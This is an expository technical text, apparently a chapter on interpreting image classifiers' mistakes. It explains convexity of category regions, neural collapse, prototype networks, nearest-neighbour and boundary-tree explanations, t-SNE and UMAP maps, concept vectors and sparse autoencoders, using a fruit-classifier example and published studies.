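The Euclidean score measures how much of the straight line between two members of a category stays inside that category. The program picks a layer of the network and two inputs that the network assigns to the same category. It places ten evenly spaced points on the line between their representations at that layer, feeds each point through the remaining layers, and records the share that the network assigns to that category. The score is the average share over many pairs.

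The graph score allows for curved regions. The program links every data point to its ten nearest neighbours and finds the shortest route through these links between two points of the same category. The pair's score is the share of intermediate points on that route that also belong to the category. Two directly linked points score 1, and two points with no route between them score 0. This score uses only real examples, whereas a point on a straight line between two examples may not correspond to any possible photograph.

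With a linear head, the regions in the last layer are convex by construction. At any point on the line between two others, each logit is a weighted average of its values at the two ends. The typical apple has a gap of 2.3 and the pear from below a gap of 1.0, so the point halfway between them has a gap of 1.65. If apple has the highest logit at both ends, it has the highest logit everywhere in between. The same is true of a head with random weights, so a perfect Euclidean score in the last layer is no evidence of human-like categories.

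Convexity is not evidence of accuracy either. The fruit classifier's apple region is perfectly convex and still contains a pear. In one of the photograph experiments by Tětková and colleagues, the head was right only 46.8% of the time, yet its regions in the last layer were also convex. The convexity scores are based on the network's own answers, so a pear misclassified as an apple counts as an apple. If the scores were based on the true labels, a category's region might not be convex.

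Real evidence has to come from earlier layers or from the graph score. A region in an earlier layer is a union of many flat-sided pieces, like the polytopes of the previous section, and could in principle have any shape. Tětková and colleagues examined five pretrained networks, each for a different kind of data. In pretraining, a network learns without category labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of its input. They compared each network with a fine-tuned version, which had trained further on labelled examples.

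The table lists the graph score that randomly assigned labels would produce. Its last column, from the *Supplementary Materials* to the 2025 version, shows how well a linear fit predicts each category's accuracy after fine-tuning from its graph score before fine-tuning, measured as the share of the variation in accuracy between categories that the fit explains.

| Data | Categories | Random graph score | Later accuracy explained |
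|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 0.1% | 7% |
| Wrist movements | 4 | 25.1% | 69% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 9.2% | 1% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 5.1% | 12% |
| Blood cells | 8 | 12.7% | 18% |

All the measured scores were well above the random ones. For blood cells, the graph score levelled off at 78.4% in the pretrained network and 98.9% in the fine-tuned one. For wrist movements, the Euclidean score was already about 80% in the first layer examined. Fine-tuning generally raised both scores. Networks thus tend to form roughly convex category regions well before the head requires them, and even before training on any labels.

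The graph score often stayed below 100% in the last layer, where the Euclidean score is always 100%. Tětková and colleagues suggest that some categories consist of separate clumps, and that closely related newsgroup topics lie so near each other that the shortest path between two examples of one topic passes through another. Separate clumps can complicate explanations of errors that rely on distance to a category's average. If red and green apples formed two distant clumps, the average apple could fall in the empty space between them, and measuring the pear's distance to that average would compare it with a fruit unlike any in the training data.

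The choice of scale also affects the two scores differently. Multiplying taper by 10 keeps a convex region convex, so the Euclidean score avoids the problem that affected distances to the boundary. But the rescaling can change which points are neighbours, and therefore change the graph score.

Convexity seems to be a weak sign of which categories a network will learn well. In the 2023 version of the paper, the correlation between a category's score before fine-tuning and its accuracy afterwards was 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For the 1,000 photograph categories in the 2025 version, it was 0.265. The high figure for wrist movements rests on four categories. The low one for spoken digits may mean little, since the fine-tuned network in the 2023 version recognised 99.89% of them, so accuracy hardly varied between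 digits. These correlations are too weak to support Jensen's (2025) claim, in the university's announcement of the paper, that a model learns a task better the more convex its regions are. They also don't establish that making regions more convex would reduce errors.

### Convex regions and human similarity judgements

To examine whether convex regions also resemble human categories, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, compared the graph score with human judgements of similarity. They used 27 broad categories chosen by people, so no classification head guaranteed that the regions would be convex. The human judgements came from 4.7 million answers to an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. For a network, the odd one out is the picture that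 remains after pairing the two with the most similar representations. Guessing would match people a third of the time, and people agree with each other 67% of the time.

In the first half of the networks, convexity and agreement with people rose together from layer to layer, but then they diverged. Agreement peaked around the middle layers, while convexity in fine-tuned networks kept rising to the end, so the two were strongly negatively correlated in those networks' late layers.

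Fine-tuning raised the convexity of the last layer in all six networks, by 27 percentage points on average, but agreement with people rose by only 0.6 points on average. In BEiT large, convexity rose from 20% to 72% while agreement fell from 37.0% to 36.3%. In data2vec base, convexity rose by 26 points and agreement fell by 7.

Dorszewski and colleagues also tried the reverse, adjusting the representations to match human judgements. In the last layer of the pretrained networks, agreement with those judgements rose by about 14 points and convexity by about 3, though convexity fell in one network. Convexity fell slightly in most of the fine-tuned networks. Human-like similarity may encourage convex regions somewhat, but convex regions clearly don't require it. A classifier can separate apples from pears without placing pears nearer to apples than to lorries.

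### When the nearest average predicts the answer

A convex region need not have a typical member at its centre, so the nearest-prototype explanation requires a further condition. For the fruit, the squared distance to the pear prototype minus the squared distance to the apple prototype works out as

prototype gap = roundness − 1.4 × taper − 0.02.

This is also a weighted sum, so the nearest-prototype rule is itself a linear head. It differs from the classifier's head, whose gap is 4 × roundness − 3 × taper − 1, and the two weight vectors point about 18 degrees apart. Both heads classify the pear seen from below as an apple. For a fruit at (0.7, 0.55), however, the classifier's gap is +0.15 and the prototype gap is −0.09. The classifier labels this fruit an apple although it is closer to the typical pear, so the explanation "it was closer to the typical apple" would be false.

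Choosing other reference points would make the explanation true. The classifier's boundary is exactly halfway between the typical apple and the point (0.16, 0.65), so the classifier behaves as if that point were its pear prototype. But a fruit at that point would be much less round than any typical pear. More generally, the regions of any linear head match a generalised Voronoi division around some set of points, but those points need not resemble anything in the training data.

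In some networks, training brings the two rules together. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this pattern in 2020 and named it neural collapse. They kept training image classifiers that no longer made errors on the training set, and observed four changes in the last layer. The representations of each category's training examples gathered more tightly around their average. The averages moved towards equal distances from one another. The head's weights for each category lined up with the direction from the overall average to that category's average. As a result, the classifier increasingly chose the category with the nearest average.

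The alignment of the weights makes the nearest-prototype reading accurate for new inputs as well as training examples, because it fixes the boundaries everywhere. In a fully collapsed network, one could explain any error by comparing two distances, but real networks only approach this state. Papyan and colleagues worked with equal numbers of examples per category. Fang and colleagues showed in 2021 that when the numbers are very unequal, the weights of the rare categories can merge instead of spreading out. A network that stopped training early may not have collapsed much. Any remaining disagreements between the classifier and the nearest-average rule occur near the boundary, where misclassified inputs also tend to lie. A high rate of agreement over all inputs can therefore hide frequent disagreement on the errors, so it makes sense to measure how often the nearest average matches the classifier's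 answer on its errors alone.

Collapse also makes errors harder to explain. If every pair of category averages is equally far apart, the distances don't show which categories are similar, and a confusion between apple and pear looks no more natural than one between apple and lorry. This could be part of the reason why the late layers of fine-tuned networks agreed less with people, although Dorszewski and colleagues did not test for it. And if all apples are mapped to nearly the same point, the last layer retains little about what any one of them looked like. As a network approaches collapse, the nearest average predicts its answer more accurately, but the last layer can reveal less about which property of the fruit led to that answer.

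### Networks that display their prototypes

Prototype-part networks are designed to recover that detail by comparing pieces of the picture with prototypes. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in 2019 under the slogan "this looks like that". The encoder produces a representation for each position in a grid over the picture. Each category has several prototypes in the same space. During training, the program moves each prototype onto the nearest representation of a patch from that category's training pictures, so every prototype can be displayed as a piece of a real photograph.

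To classify a picture, the network finds the position closest to each prototype and converts the distance into a similarity score, with smaller distances scoring higher. A linear head then takes a weighted sum of the scores. For the pear seen from below, the display might pair its round base with the base of a particular apple and list how much that match added to the apple logit.

The sum is faithful because the head uses those similarity scores. But the design doesn't guarantee that the score came from the highlighted patch, or that the resemblance a viewer sees is the one the network measured, though the display implies both.

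The covering tests by Tomczyk and colleagues showed that the first can fail, because a part's score may depend on the rest of the picture. For example, the base of the pear could get a high score because of the stalk.

Processing each part separately, as the network by Tomczyk and colleagues does, prevents this but does not explain why the network scores two parts as similar. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that barely noticeable image changes could make a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's belly, and that ordinary image compression also altered the similarity scores. In 2025 Baniecki and Biecek manipulated such networks so that they explained their classifications of birds with pictures of cars. A bird classifier that nobody has manipulated is unlikely to do this, but the result shows that closeness in the representation space need not correspond to any resemblance people can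 see. When the prototypes do look right, viewers have no reason to suspect a mismatch.

If a prototype-part network matched the pear's base to an apple's base, the match might be due to the curve of the outline, the colour of the skin or the blur of the photograph. One can test for colour by recolouring the base while keeping its outline, then recomputing the similarity. If the score barely changes, colour was probably not the reason for the match.

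## Reading a mistake from the examples that share its region

Prototype-part networks need a special design, but anyone with the training images can compare an ordinary classifier's mistake with real examples. One can retrieve training images whose representations resemble that of the misclassified image and look for what they have in common. If the images closest to the pear seen from below are all apples seen from above, the round outline is the likely cause. The result depends on how one measures closeness and which other images one compares the retrieved ones with.

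### Nearest neighbours

The simplest version computes the representation of every training image at one layer and lists the few nearest to that of the misclassified image. Suppose the pear's five nearest neighbours are all round, red apples on a white table. Only their shape can have made them neighbours, because the fruit classifier's two coordinates record neither colour nor background. But someone who sees only the photographs might just as easily conclude that the table was responsible. The same problem arises with a real network, because most of its coordinates don't correspond to a feature we can name.

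The neighbours may also suggest a different answer from the classifier's, because the head compares weighted sums, not distances to single images. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a network that named the right species for 85.83% of bird photographs. From the network's most likely species, they then chose the one whose nearest training image was most similar to the photograph in the same network's representation. This rule was right only 60.20% of the time, so it must have disagreed with the network on at least a quarter of the photographs. A vote among the 20 nearest images was right 85.46% of the time. The three or five neighbours that fit on a screen may therefore be a poor sample of what surrounds an image.

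### Boundary trees

Neighbours usually lie on the same side of the boundary as the image, so they show what the pear resembled but not how it differed from the pears the classifier gets right. Boundary trees, which Mathy and colleagues introduced in 2015 for fast classification, keep examples from both sides. To build a tree, the program takes the training images one at a time and finds the closest image already in the tree. It attaches the new image to that one if their labels differ and discards it otherwise.

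Suppose the tree starts with the typical apple. The typical pear has a different label, so the program attaches it to the apple. Another apple at (0.8, 0.2) is closest to the first apple and has the same label, so the program discards it. A pear from below at (0.8, 0.4) is also closest to the first apple but has a different label, so the program keeps it. Every link therefore joins two images with different labels. To classify a new image, the program starts at the root and keeps moving to a linked image that is closer to the new one, until no linked image is closer. It gives the new image the label of the last image it reached, and the path to that image serves as the explanation.

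In *Learning Deep Nearest Neighbor Representations Using Differentiable Boundary Trees*, Zoran, Lakshminarayanan and Blundell (2017) trained a network to produce representations suited to boundary trees. That training did not scale to large datasets, so in *Efficient learning of neighbor representations for boundary trees and forests*, Adikari and Draper (2018) replaced the trees with sets of examples.

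Wu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Shared Deep Learning Models via Explicable Boundary Trees*, used the trees to explain existing networks. They gave priority to images near the boundary, so that linked images would differ only slightly. A tree of 119 images, out of 50,000, matched a CIFAR-10 network's answers on 99.56% of images, and a tree of 102 digits matched a digit network's on 99.72%. Those figures cover all images, and agreement could be much lower on the images the networks got wrong. The digit network was wrong on 0.56% of images and its tree disagreed with it on roughly 0.28%, so the disagreements could include half of the network's errors. The CIFAR-10 network was wrong on 7.1%, so its tree must have reproduced at least about 94% of the errors.

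The high fidelity is also less surprising than it looks, because Wu and colleagues measured distances between the network's final probabilities. Two images are close by that measure if the network gives them similar probabilities, whatever they look like. When the network labelled an aeroplane a bird, the path ended at a bird with a long tail, and they concluded that the aeroplane's tail had made it resemble that bird. But the network could have scored both as probable birds for different reasons. Wu and colleagues also blamed the error on a shortage of similar aeroplanes in the training data, but confirming this would require adding some and retraining the network.

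In a pilot study, ten people chose which of ten paths gave them the most insight into an answer. They picked the tree's own path about 97% of the time, but seven of the other nine were random walks, so this mostly shows that the tree's paths look sensible. The participants' predictions were more informative. After studying pairs of images along the boundary between birds and aeroplanes, they concluded that the network would mistake birds with raised wings for aeroplanes. It did so on two test images, but Wu and colleagues had picked them. A proper check would compare the network's error rates on all birds with raised wings and on all other birds.

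### Relaxed decision regions

In *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024) compare images by which neurons they switch on. Images with the same on-off pattern in all the later layers lie in the same polytope. Two images rarely share a whole pattern, so the method looks for a small part of the pattern that several images share. All the images that match this part form a relaxed decision region.

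The method starts by counting the neurons whose states differ between two images. This count is the Hamming distance between their patterns. For a photograph labelled "stage", the four nearest training images by Hamming distance were labelled "stage" and "oboe" and mostly showed people performing. They still differed from the photograph in 2,741 to 2,837 neurons. The four nearest by straight-line distance included a spider web and a dishrag, and differed in 3,403 to 4,464 neurons.

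The image and its nearest neighbours, usually five to ten images in total, form the group to explain. The program considers only neurons that are in the same state for the whole group. For each one, it compares how often the neuron is on in the group and in a contrast set, normally the rest of the training data. It then picks the neurons with the largest differences, usually 9 to 15. Picking them greedily, one at a time, gives the best combination here because each neuron adds its own difference to the total regardless of the others.

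Chang and colleagues explain an error by using images of the true category as the contrast set. The fruit example shows why this choice matters. Suppose the classifier also recognises lorries, dogs and many other things, and that the pear seen from below and its neighbours agree on three neurons.

| Neuron | State in the pear and its neighbours | On in the rest of the training data | On in pears |
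|---|---|---|---|
| A | on | 10% | 80% |
| B | on | 40% | 5% |
| C | off | 70% | 75% |

Suppose the program picks two neurons. With the rest of the training data as the contrast set, it picks A and C, with differences of 90 and 70 percentage points. Neuron A might respond to any smooth fruit, which separates the group from lorries but does not help explain why the classifier predicted apple rather than pear. With pears as the contrast set, the program picks B and C, with differences of 95 and 75 points. Neuron B might respond to a round outline without a neck.

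Chang and colleagues applied this to a French bulldog that a network had labelled a saluki, a tall, slender hound. The region contained salukis and komondors, another large breed. The researchers then displayed where in the pictures the chosen neurons' channels were active, and concluded that the dog's long legs had caused the mistake. For a solar dish labelled an aircraft carrier, the region contained examples of both.

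Chang and colleagues also examined two errors from ImageNet-X, a version of ImageNet in which people have noted what is unusual about each picture. The network had labelled a frying pan as an ear of corn and a reel as a carousel. According to the notes, the first picture was a close-up of raw fries in the pan, and the second showed a child holding the reel. They used these notes to check what their method had found, but the notes record what people thought was odd about the pictures, not what the network used to classify them.

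### Whether the shared property caused the error

The explanation about the legs may be right, but it rests on one chosen picture and on a person's interpretation of the highlighted areas. Another region, built around a correctly labelled saluki, also seemed to be about legs, and it included a picture labelled "parallel bars". So legs alone probably do not make the network predict "saluki".

A more basic problem is that the program picks neurons by how often they are on, not by how they affect the answer. Neuron B in the fruit example could be on for every neighbour and off for nearly every pear, yet have no effect on either logit. One could test for an effect by setting the chosen neurons to their typical values for French bulldogs, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the logit gap between saluki and French bulldog falls. Changing the same number of randomly picked neurons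 would show how much of the fall comes simply from disturbing the network. The test should include every error of this type, not just those with a plausible explanation. One could also cover the legs in the picture, though the cover itself might affect the answer.

Bau and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2020 on a network that recognises scenes. Switching off the few units that mattered most for ski resorts made the network much worse at recognising them. This shows the units matter for a whole category, but to explain an error, we have to show that they changed one particular answer.

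The main numerical test by Chang and colleagues instead measured purity, the share of a region's pictures that have the same breed as the picture it was built around. They trained three networks only to tell cats from dogs, then built regions around 50 random pictures from a set with 37 breeds. Random groups would score about 3%. They compared the regions with plain nearest neighbours and concept vectors.

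| Method | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed decision region | 35.1% | 40.8% | 34.6% |
| Concept vector, from neighbours by on-off pattern | 31.4% | 38.7% | 32.3% |
| Nearest neighbours by on-off pattern | 30.3% | 32.8% | 32.9% |
| Nearest neighbours by straight-line distance | 18.3% | 16.6% | 27.5% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary nearest neighbours came from comparing on-off patterns, which added two to three times as much purity as the choice of neurons did. The networks had evidently learned something about breeds without being trained to. But the test did not involve explaining any errors, and purity does not measure whether such explanations are faithful. A region containing only beagles would score 100% even if the network had recognised the dogs by their collars.

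### Two-dimensional maps

One can plot all the images as dots on a plane instead of retrieving a few neighbours, then colour the dots by category and mark the errors. The usual program for this is t-SNE. For each image, it converts the distances to all the others into probabilities that they are its neighbours. It then moves the dots until a similar calculation on the plane gives roughly the same probabilities.

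Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, made such plots for a network that distinguishes two types of white blood cell, and marked the misclassified cells. They also estimated a boundary by assigning each point on the plot to the type the network predicted for most of the three nearest dots. This boundary separates dots on the plot, so a cell's distance from it may not match its distance from the network's own boundary. The researchers warned that a cluster's area and the distance between well-separated clusters generally mean nothing.

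Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that t-SNE can plot two clean clusters from data with almost no separation. The pear from below has a squared distance of 0.10 to the typical apple and 0.32 to the typical pear, so the typical pear is about 1.8 times as far away. If the squared distance between every pair of images grows by 100, which is possible in a space with enough dimensions, the typical pear is only 0.1% farther away than the typical apple. t-SNE still produces exactly the same plots, because the added constant cancels when it converts distances into probabilities.

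A cluster in a t-SNE plot also doesn't prove that there is one in the data. Bergam and colleagues could make t-SNE draw strikingly different pictures of 200 equally spaced points by changing the distances between them by about 1%. They constructed these examples deliberately, and earlier proofs show that t-SNE does draw well-separated round clusters as clusters. Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE can't place one point far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside clusters. This is the most worrying result for explaining errors, because a pear unlike anything in the training data could appear among the apples, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that it closely resembled them.

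UMAP, a popular alternative, starts from random choices. In an example from *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), one run put points of one class between parts of another, and a second run with the same settings did not. Running UMAP several times can therefore expose some false patterns.

Better software can't remove the problem entirely. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) treated the data as a network of neighbours and asked how many dimensions a plot needs to keep neighbours close and non-neighbours apart. For the vast majority of possible networks, that number grows with the number of points, so two or three dimensions eventually become too few. Networks built from real images are not random, and some simple structures fit on a plane, but the result also holds for typical networks with clear clusters.

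A decision map is meant to show the classifier's actual boundary. The program places the training images on a plane, for example with UMAP. An inverse projection then turns every pixel of the plane into an artificial input, the classifier labels that input, and the program colours the pixel by its label. Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, found that these artificial inputs always form something like a surface, however many dimensions the data have. A decision map is therefore a curved version of the flat slices that SplineCam draws, and it shows the boundary only where the surface crosses it.

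Wang and Telea measured the loss in a follow-up, *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*. Around a typical image of a handwritten digit, the data varied in about 20 independent directions. After the digits were projected onto the plane and mapped back, between 2.5 and 7.6 directions remained for three common methods. The artificial inputs between the digits varied in almost exactly two directions.

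The maps also misrepresented boundaries whose true shape was known. Wang and Telea trained simple classifiers on three measurements of iris flowers so they could draw the real boundaries in three dimensions. One classifier had a flat boundary, but two of the six map methods drew it as jagged because the surfaces of their maps were crumpled. Another classifier had a category in two separate pieces, and none of the six maps showed both. The smoother maps avoided false jaggedness but tended to lie farther from the real data.

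To check a misclassified image, the user can compare the classifier's answer with the colour at the image's position on the map. The artificial input at the pear's position is usually not the pear itself, so the pixel can have the colour for pear even though the classifier answered apple. If the colour and the answer differ, the map can't explain that error. *LCIP* (2026) proposes an inverse projection whose surface the user can move through the data space. This could show more of the boundary, though still only one surface at a time.

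### Whether similar examples help people judge an answer

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested whether seeing similar training images helps people notice errors. They showed 320 people without special training a picture, the network's answer and its confidence, and asked whether the answer was right. Some also saw a heat map or the three nearest training images from the category the network had chosen. On ImageNet, people who saw the training images judged 76.08% of the answers correctly, compared with 72.44% for those who saw only the confidence and 73.85% for the best heat map. On dog breeds, the training images lowered people's accuracy from 61.71% to 57.20%. About two-thirds of the network's answers were wrong, so someone who rejected every answer would have beaten both groups on dogs.

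Neighbours probably mislead people about similar breeds because the program picks them for their similarity. A person who doubts that a pear is an apple may stop doubting after seeing the three apples that look most like it. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which Kenny and colleagues showed misclassified digits to people, and those who also saw neighbours rated the errors as less incorrect. In a study of bird species by Taesiri and colleagues, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), people who saw examples from the predicted species accepted as many as 81.5% of the wrong answers.

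The results were better when people had to predict the classifier's behaviour. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) gave people pictures with their true labels and asked whether a classifier would get them right. Seeing each picture's neighbours in the representation space improved the predictions, but the neighbours also seemed to change how people themselves classified the pictures.

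In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues tested a remedy by showing people one neighbour from each of the network's five most likely species instead of five from its first choice. Half of the network's answers in the test were wrong. The 33 people who saw only the first choice rejected 22.28% of the wrong answers, while the 27 who saw all five species rejected 49.31%. The second group also accepted fewer of the right answers, 79.78% compared with 90.99%. Overall accuracy was 54.55% for the first group and 64.58% for the second.

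That advantage depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The bird classifier in the test was normally right 88.59% of the time. If people behaved the same way at that rate, those who saw five species would judge about 76% of its answers correctly, and those who saw only one would judge about 83% correctly. Showing five species instead of one would improve people's overall accuracy only if the classifier was wrong more than about 29% of the time. People who saw five would still catch more than twice as many errors, which may matter more where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

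## Naming the property that put an input in the wrong region

A viewer who is shown similar training images must still work out which shared property caused the error. Another method is to start with a list of properties, such as stripes, snow or blur, and calculate how much more or less of each would have corrected the answer. This requires a way to add or remove a property in a representation whose coordinates have no names.

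### Fitting a concept vector

In the fruit classifier, one can add taper to a photograph's representation by raising the taper coordinate. A real network may still have a direction in representation space along which photographs become more tapered. A concept vector is an estimate of that direction. Kim and colleagues introduced concept vectors in 2018.

To fit a vector for stripes, someone collects pictures with stripes and pictures without them, and the encoder turns each picture into a point. A simple linear classifier then finds a flat boundary that separates the two groups as well as possible. The concept vector has length 1 and points straight out of this boundary on the striped side. A picture's distance from the boundary, positive on the striped side and negative on the other, measures how striped it is. The network itself doesn't use this boundary, which only defines the property.

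Suppose the examples for taper differ only in taper, and the boundary between tapered and untapered lies at 0.5. The concept vector is then (0, 1), and the pear photographed from below, with a taper of 0.4, lies 0.1 on the untapered side. Multiplying the vector's numbers by the matching weights, 4 and −3, and adding the products gives −3, so each unit of movement along the vector lowers the apple–pear gap by 3. The same calculation works for any concept vector in a layer that feeds a linear head.

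Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, points out that the technique assumes that a flat boundary can separate the examples and that a single direction captures most of what the property means. The second assumption would fail if, say, striped animals differed from plain animals in one direction and striped shirts differed from plain shirts in another.

The method of fitting matters too. Walker proposes pairing examples that lie opposite each other across the border between the two groups, and taking the direction most similar to the lines that join them. In a small digit network, where the concepts were the digits themselves, this vector almost always raised the target digit's logit more than the usual one did. But a bigger effect doesn't make it a better estimate of a property, because the direction with the biggest effect on a gap is the gap's own weight vector, which may not represent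 anything people can name.

### Conceptual counterfactual explanations

Kim and colleagues used concept vectors to measure how sensitive a whole category is to a property. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) uses them to explain single errors. A counterfactual is a changed version of an input or representation that the classifier assigns to another category. The method looks for a counterfactual that differs from the original in a few named properties.

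The method starts with a concept bank, a collection of vectors for properties that might matter. The researchers' bank covered 170 properties, including objects (a mirror), settings (a street), textures (metal) and image qualities (blurriness). They usually fitted each vector to 100 pictures with the property and 100 without it. These pictures need not come from the classifier's training data. They then tested the vectors on other pictures and dropped two, for "mouse" and "awning", that were right less than 70% of the time.

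For a misclassified picture, the method gives every concept a score. It multiplies each concept's vector by its score, adds the results to the picture's representation and passes the sum to the rest of the network. A search adjusts the scores to minimise

loss + 0.1 × (sum of the scores' absolute values) + 0.01 × (square root of the sum of their squares).

The loss falls as the probability of the true category rises, so it pushes the search towards a correct answer. The next term keeps the explanation sparse by holding most scores at or near zero, because a concept that barely helps lowers the loss by less than the penalty its score adds. The last term is much smaller and mainly discourages very large scores.

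Without further limits, the search could add absurd amounts of a property. The changed representation can't contain more of a property than the largest amount in the examples that defined it, which counts as one unit. A score can't be positive if the picture already has the property, or negative if the picture lacks it. Abid and colleagues used a classifier that had seen dogs only with water or with a bed to show why these validity limits matter. When it failed to recognise a dog in water, a simpler version of the method without the limits suggested adding water.

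In the main illustration, a network labelled a zebra an African hunting dog. A large positive score for stripes means that adding stripes would make "zebra" more probable, so the explanation is that the stripes were too faint. A large negative score for a property such as polka dots means that removing it would help. The scores don't describe the smallest correction, because the loss keeps falling after the answer has changed.

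In most of these experiments, the concept vectors lay in the layer just before a linear head, so adding one unit of stripes changes the gap between the zebra and hunting dog scores by the same amount in every picture. If two zebras are mistaken for hunting dogs and no third category interferes, their explanations can differ only if their score gaps or limits differ.

### Errors with a known cause

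Abid and colleagues tested whether the method finds the real reason for an error by building classifiers with known faults. They trained each of 20 classifiers to recognise five kinds of animal, using pictures in which one kind always appeared with the same object or setting. In one classifier's training pictures, dogs always appeared in snow. That classifier later recognised 76% of dogs in snow and 12% of dogs elsewhere. For each classifier, the researchers took 50 misclassified pictures that lacked the object or setting used in training, and counted how often the method ranked that object or setting among its top three concepts.

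The joint search found the planted property in 95% of the pictures on average, compared with 91% for scoring each concept separately, 73% for an earlier method called CoCoX, and 2% for random choice. The joint search helped most when the dogs had always appeared with chairs, where it found the property in 98% of pictures, compared with 36% for separate scoring. It also found the property in most scenarios when only about 20% of the training pictures of that animal contained it.

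The researchers ran the same test on a control classifier with no planted fault. In 17 of the 20 scenarios, the property never reached the top three, but water ranked in the top three for 66% of the birds and "horse" for 50% of the dogs. These could be false alarms, or the control classifier could have learned milder versions of the same associations from ordinary pictures.

In another test, the researchers caused the errors themselves. ImageNet's pictures of Granny Smith apples are all in colour, so the researchers gradually turned 25 such pictures grey. As the probability of "Granny Smith" fell, the greenness score rose on average, with a few exceptions. The network labelled one apple "mortar". When they removed the red from a picture of a strawberry until the network misclassified it, the method identified redness as the most important concept. This is strong evidence for the method, because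 only the colour had changed.

The cause is less certain in the medical cases. One classifier sorted images into 114 skin conditions with only 20% accuracy. Its training data for allergic contact dermatitis contained 259 images of the lightest skin tones, 137 of intermediate tones and 24 of dark ones. Dark skin had one of the three most negative scores for 23 of the 24 misclassified test images of this condition on dark skin. Another classifier was trained to detect collapsed lungs using only chest X-rays taken from the front or back. The side view had the most negative score for all 150 misclassified X-rays taken from the side.

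Both results match known gaps in the training data, and specialists found the explanations plausible. But every image in each group had the property that the method identified, and Abid and colleagues didn't report the scores of dark-skin or side-view images that the classifiers got right. If those images had similar scores, the property would not explain why the classifiers got some images wrong and others right. The method also sometimes returned "water" or "ashcan" for pictures of skin, which the researchers attributed to similar textures.

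### Two sufficient explanations for one pear

Even a perfect concept bank can leave more than one explanation for an error. Earlier, rescaling the encoder switched the explanation of the pear's error between "it was too round" and "it didn't taper enough". Either explanation is sufficient even within one model, because the answer can be corrected by lowering only the roundness to just under 0.55 or raising only the taper to just over 0.73.

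The two explanations are compatible, because the error required both high roundness and low taper and would have disappeared if either had been typical of a pear. Choosing between them is necessary only when someone wants a single answer, which a sparsity penalty encourages, and the choice then depends on the standard used. The table is again based on assumed standard deviations among pears of 0.1 for roundness and 0.2 for taper.

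| | Raise taper alone | Lower roundness alone |
|---|---|---|
| Change in original units | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Change in standard deviations | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviations from the typical pear afterwards | 4.0 | 2.5 |

The change to roundness is smaller in the original units, but the change to taper is smaller relative to how much pears vary. Changing the roundness has better data support, meaning that the resulting point lies closer to real examples of the category. Raising only the taper would leave the pear as round as before, and few pears are both that round and that tapered.

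Conceptual counterfactuals use yet another standard, in which one unit of a concept is the largest amount in the bank. Suppose that one unit is 0.5 for taper and 0.3 for roundness. Reaching the boundary then takes 0.67 units of taper or 0.83 units of roundness, so changing taper has the smaller penalty. If the bank also contained a picture of a rounder fruit that raised the unit of roundness to 0.4, reaching the boundary would take only 0.63 units of roundness, and changing roundness would have the smaller penalty. The explanation can therefore depend on a single extreme picture that the classifier never saw.

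Collecting more errors wouldn't help to choose between taper and roundness either, unless the validity limits ruled one of them out for some of the pears. With this head, adding a third of the gap in taper or removing a quarter of it in roundness corrects any pear with a positive gap. Abid and colleagues can fit one shared set of scores to a whole batch of errors, which shows whether an explanation holds broadly, but a shared fit wouldn't distinguish between two corrections that both work on every pear.

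A second photograph of the same pear would be more informative. Suppose a side view lies at (0.45, 0.75), where the gap is −1.45. The gaps for the two photographs then differ by 2.45, of which roundness accounts for 1.4 and taper for 1.05. The camera angle changed both properties, so neither alone explains the error. Without a second photograph, it seems best to report both sufficient changes and the scale used to compare them.

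### Learning the list of properties from data

A concept bank contains only the properties that someone thought to include. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns directions from a larger network's representations, without anyone naming properties in advance. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applied one to a classifier that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy.

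The aircraft classifier's last image-processing stage divides each picture into a grid of 7 × 7 positions and describes each position with 768 numbers. The first half of the autoencoder turns these into 8,192 numbers, called features, which are all zero or positive. Each feature has its own direction in the original space. The second half multiplies each direction by the value of its feature and adds up the results to reconstruct the 768 numbers. Training minimises

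reconstruction error + 0.01 × average size of the features.

The penalty pushes most features to zero, so the autoencoder has to describe each position with a few directions. Researchers hope each direction will stand for one recognisable property, since only a few properties are likely to be present at any one position. People name a feature by looking at the parts of pictures where it is strongest. Sharma found features that responded mainly to rear landing gear, to passenger windows or to the struts between a biplane's wings, though none of the features chosen for closer study responded to just one part.

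### Ranking learned directions by their effect

To find which of thousands of features a classifier uses, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, developed DiDAE, a system that ranks features by how often changing them changes the classifier's answer. Their main example was a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. They took 6,144 features from a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on CLIP's representations, although the classifier used a different network's representations.

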